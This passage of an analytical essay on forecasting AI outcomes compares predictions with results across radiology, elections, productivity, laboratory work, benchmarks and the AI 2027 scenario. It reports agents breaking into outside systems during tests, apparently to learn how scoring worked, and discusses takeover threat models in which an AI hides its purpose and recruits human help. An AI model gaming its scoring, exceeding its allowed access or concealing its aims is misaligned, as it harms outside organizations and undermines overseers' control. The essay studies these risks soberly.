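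Writers who agree about a problem can easily forget that their plan needs other people to agree too, and adding detail won't necessarily reveal the omission. The AI Futures Project recommends outside reviewers partly for this reason. It also warns that writing a story can make its author too confident in it, and that finding a story in which a policy works is only a minimum requirement. A policy could meet that requirement and still have a 2% chance of success.

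Another way to test a policy is to consider how it would work in several possible futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for British officials. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and poorly controlled systems pose severe risks.

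The office chose the scenarios for variety. For the first edition, in 2023, it picked five major uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition updates these and treats job loss as a sixth uncertainty.

All five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and ask how it would perform. A retraining scheme might do well in "Augmented Growth", where AI creates many new roles, and badly in "Transformation Economy", where AI displaces workers on a large scale. An official could then look for early signs of which scenario was happening, or design a scheme that could be adjusted.

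The Government Office for Science says the scenarios aren't predictions and gives no estimate of how likely each one is. So a policy that works in four of the five doesn't have an 80% chance of working. The set would be quite different if the experts had voted for the five most probable futures.

### Working backwards from a catastrophe

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining three threats that an AI might exploit: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether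 an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

The team concluded that extinction through nuclear war was very unlikely but couldn't rule it out through the other two routes, although each would be immensely difficult to bring about. They also concluded that on any of these routes, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development as a precaution because people would lose its benefits.

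The four requirements are more useful than the overall verdict because several routes share these steps. Researchers can test whether AI systems hide their intentions or persuade people to help them, and watch for systems that keep running without human maintenance. The team expects an attempt to fail if any one of the four is missing, so preventing one would block all three routes.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that a very capable AI would not be limited to three methods. It also argues that the RAND team overlooked an easier route, in which an AI first takes control of society and can then do whatever it likes over any length of time. Its example is the Netherlands in 1940, which surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the population.

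Loss of control is an important omission, since many researchers consider it the main route. But the Dutch example makes a takeover look too easy. The German army had already overrun much of the country when German aircraft bombed Rotterdam, so the figure of 0.01% leaves out most of what the conquest required. An AI takeover needs its own trace, including what would do the work the army did. One commenter also defended RAND on the grounds that it had deliberately studied a narrow question.

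The disagreement is partly about the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often treat as one: everyone dies; civilization collapses beyond repair; or people survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose any say over the future. Evidence that the first would be very difficult to cause has little bearing on the third, which might not involve any violence.

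They then describe an approach they call pathway-and-barrier. In a typical route to disaster, a failure or harmful use of AI has serious effects, which spread widely despite attempts to stop them. For the result to be permanent, efforts to preserve or rebuild something must also fail. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every transition needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption, for example, doesn't show that people would fail to recover from it.

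The method also shows where a defence would help. Spare equipment and stored supplies could keep a disaster from becoming permanent even if nobody prevented the disaster itself. But Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, so their method can organize a disagreement about the size of the risk but not settle it.

### Estimates for events that have never happened

Insurers sometimes have to estimate losses from unprecedented events. The US Treasury, for instance, sends them a detailed account of an invented terrorist attack and asks how much they would lose. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI, but also asking insurers to estimate how likely each event is.

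In one scheme, a group writes a specific story about an AI catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, estimates how likely the story's events are over a given period and how much damage they would do. The first group combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes another story. The underwriters revise their estimates as real events occur.

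Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. If a type of event happens λ times a year on average, and each one costs ξ on average, the expected loss per year is

λ × ξ.

An event that happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion adds $200 million to the expected annual loss. Types of event that nobody has imagined add nothing to the calculation, although they may add a lot to the real risk. People write more stories so that they can include more of these events. Without these stories, people tend to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

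Keeping the two groups separate is a sensible protection against actualization neglect, because people who have spent weeks imagining a disaster are badly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues also want the stories to include points where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, so that readers learn where someone could intervene. They expect the process to curb exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because underwriters can give implausible stories a low probability.

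The scheme has two problems. First, underwriters would have no past claims to go by for most AI disasters, so their figures would be educated guesses. Second, someone has to decide which details of the story are essential, and that decision could greatly change the estimate. An accident at one particular power station on one particular Tuesday has a probability close to zero, so the useful figure is the chance of any accident of that kind.

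### What a trace can miss

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to trace a failure back to its possible causes. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that won't start and asked how often each cause was to blame. Some people saw a full tree, and others saw one with several major branches removed. The shortened tree still had a branch for "all other problems", but people moved less than half of the missing probability there. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, even though they knew about the missing causes.

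Someone reading a trace of an AI scenario is in a similar position, and usually knows much less about the subject than a mechanic knows about cars. An "other routes" entry is worth including, but people will probably give it too little weight. It is safer to ask someone else to list the routes before they see the first list.

A computer can also help trace scenarios. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) describe a program that starts from a given situation and finds every outcome that a set of permitted events can produce. They gave it the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Five of the 15 possible pairs of countries were at war in at least one resulting scenario, including all three pairs that actually went to war in the next five years. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

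That result is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the countries were already hostile and the researchers published their model after the wars had started. In a second test, on shipping, the program found the 2021 Suez Canal blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. Abdelwahed and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking the outcomes by likelihood. The program can therefore suggest routes that people have overlooked, but people still have to supply the possible events and estimate the probabilities.

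Another danger is false precision. A forecaster could combine the early results for AI-designed drugs with the newer industry rates for the last two steps, which gives

0.875 × 0.4 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 17.7%.

The 0.4 comes from only ten drugs. By the usual statistical standard, four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 74%, so the chance of approval could be anywhere from 5% to 33%. Reporting 17.7% without that range would be misleading.

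Some quantities shouldn't be given a number. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as one quantity minus another, but they add that neither has an agreed measure, so the formula is only shorthand for a question. Anyone who filled in the two values and published the difference would be making up the result.

Base rates also depend on the reference class, the group of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. In the 2011–2020 figures, about 24% of the blood disorder drugs that entered trials won approval, compared with about 4% of the drugs for urological conditions. The rate for rare diseases of all kinds was about 17%. A drug for a rare lung disease belongs to several such groups, so someone who wants a high or low estimate can choose the group that gives it.

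The choice also affects how we read the results for AI-designed drugs. Their success rate in Phase I is 88%, while Norstella puts the industry's rate below 40% for the latest three-year period. But the industry's rate was above 75% in 2006–08, so some of the gap between AI-designed drugs and the recent industry rate may reflect which diseases companies choose and how early they give up on a drug.

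Forecasters can reduce the problem by reporting estimates from several reference classes and by asking why past attempts failed. If a drug failed because it had the wrong target, for example, a better molecule wouldn't have helped. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from Phase I to the market. Someone assessing the company's lung drug might learn more from the evidence for its target than from the fact that an AI designed it.

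## Scenarios compared with what happened

The cases below are more useful for showing which steps forecasters missed and which obstacles sceptics overrated than for measuring how common either mistake is. Most of them are well known because somebody turned out to be strikingly wrong, so they can't show how often actualization neglect or its opposite occurs. To find that out, someone would have to collect a large, unbiased sample of AI scenarios and check each one.

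### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the other AI researchers on stage.

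The ten years have now passed. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the number rose by 55%, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business). *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) cites an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

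Hinton was closer to the truth about how well AI would do in tests. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But many models lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy outside the hospital that supplied their training data. Most models also answer only one question, such as whether a scan shows a broken rib, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

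Other obstacles have little to do with accuracy. Regulators require much stronger evidence before they let a model work without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's health programmes, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI had made that part instant and changed nothing else, the same staff could have handled about 1.56 times as many cases (1/(1 − 0.36), by Amdahl's law). Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans quicker and cheaper to produce, so growing demand would have used up much of the gain.

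One of Mousa's readers objects that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read images. For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, the same calculation gives ten times as many cases, and rising demand could not absorb that increase as easily.

Hinton's audience could have checked his forecast against an earlier attempt to use software to read scans. In 1998, American regulators approved software for spotting breast cancer on X-rays, and by 2010 doctors used it for about 74% of such X-rays in the country. But researchers who studied 43 clinics found that those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using such software caught barely half of the cancers, while specialists without it caught 68%. Many doctors seem to have become less careful when the computer flagged nothing. The newer software works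 very differently, but this history was a good reason to doubt that success in tests would carry over to clinics.

The employment figures have limits too. The American population has aged and more people have health insurance, so demand for radiologists would probably have risen anyway, and nobody knows how many radiologists there would be without AI. Their high salaries partly reflect a shortage, which predictions like Hinton's may have made slightly worse. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Ten years of growth also don't show that the job will be safe for another twenty.

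According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the speed of change but right about its direction. He expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and more accurate. That may well happen, but it is a much weaker claim than the one behind his advice to stop training them.

### Deepfakes and elections

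Nearly half of the world's population could vote in elections in 2023 and 2024. Many people feared that deepfakes, realistic AI-generated recordings of things that never happened, would decide some of the results. *Don't Panic Yet* collects several of these predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

For a deepfake to decide an election, somebody has to make it, and it has to reach enough voters who haven't made up their minds. They have to believe it and vote differently because of it, and the race has to be close enough for those votes to change the result. AI makes the first step much cheaper but helps less with the others.

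In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. In one collection of false claims about the US election, misleading material made without AI was seven times as common as AI-generated content.

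The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the recording needed only 20 minutes and $1. But a voice impersonator could also have made it, and either way the plan relied on voters believing that the president was calling to ask them not to vote.

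Even a message that reaches voters usually changes little. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

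Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were partly evaluating their own prediction. Their database contains only cases that someone noticed, and another list has 133 cases. Counting deepfakes doesn't measure their effect on voters. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, which could matter even if no election result changed.

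Fears about AI in elections returned before the US midterms of 3 November 2026. In early October, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) said that 2024 was supposed to have been the "first AI election". Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described ads featuring defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

There was far more AI content in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced political ads by early September, with total spending of just under $80 million. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports close to 300 ads by the last weekend before the vote and spending of over $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. The true numbers are probably higher, because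 the researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing.

More than 90% of the money spent on AI-generated political ads supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes an ad in which Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hides in a Trojan horse and plots to take over the state. Another AI ad showed James Talarico, who was running in Texas, defacing a Bible. Both candidates won.

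These results can't show whether the ads worked. Many polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and the ads may have helped some Republicans lose by less. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, had won his party's primary after an AI ad showed his rival dancing with a Democrat, but that is equally weak evidence that such ads work. NHPR based its verdict on the opinions of campaign strategists. Bode and Groome (2026) say in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain open. Answering them would take experiments that randomly assign which voters see an ad.

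The midterms were also a poor test of the original scenario because many of the ads were too absurd to deceive anyone. One voter told NHPR that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake". A Republican strategist expects that viewers won't be able to tell the difference by 2028. In the experiments where AI out-persuaded champion debaters, the AI conversed with people, whereas ads are not interactive.

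Foreign governments had trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that three networks of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts to target the United States, Israel and France at once. Some interference may have gone undetected. Warnings may also have prevented some, since AI companies set up teams to monitor harmful content. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, thinks it is too early to say whether such safeguards worked. He is more worried that people will gradually lose trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

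### Time saved at work

People can misjudge how AI affects even their own work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares expected and measured gains in programming and medicine. In a trial by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

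Lobentanzer attributes the delay to reviewing, fixing and integrating the AI's code, which took more time than the AI had saved by writing it. Economists predicted a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, both less accurate than the programmers' own prediction.

Microsoft advertised that its software for drafting doctors' notes saved an average of five minutes per visit. In a trial with 238 doctors, the software had no statistically significant effect on the time they spent on notes, while a competing product cut it by 9.5%. Doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits. At that rate, a tool that saved five minutes per use would save an average of about 1 minute 40 seconds per visit, before any time spent correcting mistakes. In a separate study, 86.5% of doctors thought they were spending less time on notes, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured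 times.

Expectations can also be too low. In another trial Lobentanzer cites, programmers with AI finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. He therefore seems to overstate his case when he says that checking and correcting uses up much of the time saved in every controlled trial he reviewed.

METR's result is also old by the standards of AI, since the programmers used tools from early 2025. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. Many programmers had declined to do some tasks without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

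Saving a programmer's time is only one step towards software that people use. In September 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law shows how such a gap can arise. If coding had been about 36% of the work in a release and became 2.8 times faster, while the rest took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%.

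The gap between releases and downloads has a different explanation. Downloads depend on how many new programs people want, and someone who already has a good calendar app may ignore ten new ones. But download counts leave out software that a company writes for its own staff, and they may not capture improvements to existing programs. Some of the benefit may also take longer to appear.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

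AI systems do well on written biology tests, which led to fears that they would let untrained people do difficult laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial with 153 novices. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters, nearly tripling them, or anything in between. People with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

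The trial is a good reason not to infer practical skill from written tests. It is much weaker evidence that AI can't help novices at all. Participants also used mid-2025 models, which are less capable than those of late 2026.

### AI agents that broke into outside systems

Until recently, AIs that broke into a company's computers without being told to appeared mostly in fiction, such as the story about Sable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

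A break-in doesn't require a desire for power. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Isolating agents during a dangerous test is also a step that can fail, like any other step in a plan. A sceptic would therefore have been wrong to dismiss this scenario on the grounds that AI systems have no desire for power or that companies isolate them during such tests.

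These incidents happened during tests in which developers had given the agents hacking tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how AI systems behave when doing ordinary office work. They also fall far short of a takeover. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it ended, moved to contain them and later paused some of its training. Someone who treats the break-ins as proof that AI will take over has left out the steps between entering a computer and controlling a society, and how people would respond.

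### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story from April 2025, describes AI systems that do more and more of the research needed to build their successors. In its darker ending, they wipe out humanity. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule, but estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. It later raised that estimate to about 75%.

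We can roughly convert these figures into delays. In the story, an AI that is better at AI research than any human arrives in September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would arrive after about 45 months, at the end of 2028. At 75%, it would arrive after about 39 months, in mid-2028. This assumes a constant pace, although in the story progress speeds up as AI takes over more research. The group also graded its own predictions. Most of the story's biggest claims, including humanity's loss of control, concern later years, so its success in predicting 2025 is only weak evidence for them.

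In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the AI 2027 story "a house of improbable longshots". He complained that it introduces a series of ever more capable AI systems without explaining how anyone builds them, and that it ignores the industry's history of broken promises, such as driverless cars by 2017. He also noted that only one of the three forecasters in the story's own appendix was at least 50% confident that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2027.

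Marcus particularly doubted that AI agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. He seems to have been right about the date. Anthropic estimates that its AI, Claude, led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026. But Marcus also thought such agents would probably remain demonstrations for years, whereas Anthropic estimates that Claude's share had risen to 26% by August 2026.

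That estimate deserves some caution, because Anthropic used its own models to make it, and the programmers in METR's study were wrong about how much AI had helped them. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents had done all the engineering in two research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. It is still uncertain how good the agents are at research, but companies clearly use them for real work.

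Marcus also tried to estimate how likely the whole story was. He supposed that it needed eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, which gives

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about one in 26 billion. He called 5% generous, but gave no evidence for that figure or for treating the conditions as independent. A breakthrough that made AI agents reliable, for example, would probably make several of the later steps more likely. If the first condition has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is about one in 2,560, which is ten million times higher.

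Marcus's figure also applies to only one story. AI could cause a catastrophe in 2032 in a different way, and the story would still be false. Marcus accepts some of this uncertainty, since he says he can't promise that human-level AI won't arrive within ten years, and he wants governments to prepare.

Marcus also combined two claims that need separate evidence. He claimed that a missed step would delay everything after it and that it would make the scenario fail. So far, the slower pace in 2025 supports only the first claim, although he expected a delay of years or even decades.

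### Benchmarks

Expert forecasters have also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal.

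The tournament also asked about three other benchmarks, which are standardized tests of AI. Across all four, superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. If the four results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would almost never be that unlucky. But faster progress in language models probably contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

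The problem seems to have continued. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its typical expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Progress on a benchmark depends on far fewer outside events than a change in employment or an election result does. No patient has to enrol and no insurer has to agree, so a forecaster who allows for the usual delays can easily overestimate how long progress will take. The same person can therefore expect too little of AI's abilities and still expect AI to change people's lives too soon. Benchmark questions can also leak into an AI's training data, so a high score may exaggerate what the AI can do elsewhere.

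### Forecasts and results

| Forecast | Omitted or overestimated step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five or ten years, so stop training them | Omitted accuracy outside tests, permission, insurance, other duties and growing demand | About 10% more US radiologists after ten years |
| Deepfakes will decide elections in 2024 | Omitted the difficulty of reaching and persuading voters | Little visible effect in the cases people found |
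| AI ads will sway the 2026 US midterms | Omitted the same difficulty | No visible effect from over $187 million of ads, but nobody measured their influence |
| Programmers in METR's first trial: AI will save us 24% of our time | Omitted most of the work of checking and correcting | They took 19% longer with early-2025 tools, but a later trial pointed to a saving |
| Faster coding will put much more software into use | Omitted the other work on a release, and users' limited demand | Coding activity up by as much as 180%, releases by 30%, no matching rise in downloads |
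| AI will enable novices to do difficult laboratory work | Overestimated how far written advice replaces practical skill | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without, too few to rule out a large effect either way |
| AI agents won't attack outside systems unless someone tells them to | Overestimated the isolation of tests, and assumed that an attack requires a desire for power | Agents from two companies broke into outside systems in 2026 |
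| *AI 2027*: the pace of AI progress in 2025 | Overestimated the speed of early steps | About 65% of the predicted pace, later nearer 75%, by its authors' own grading |
| Marcus, 2025: useful AI research agents are probably years away | Overestimated how long it would take to get beyond demonstrations | Not there by the end of 2025, but in substantial use by August 2026, by Anthropic's own estimate |
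| Tournament forecasters, 2022: AI will probably not win mathematical gold by 2025 | Overestimated the difficulty of the remaining technical steps | Two companies announced gold-medal results in July 2025 |
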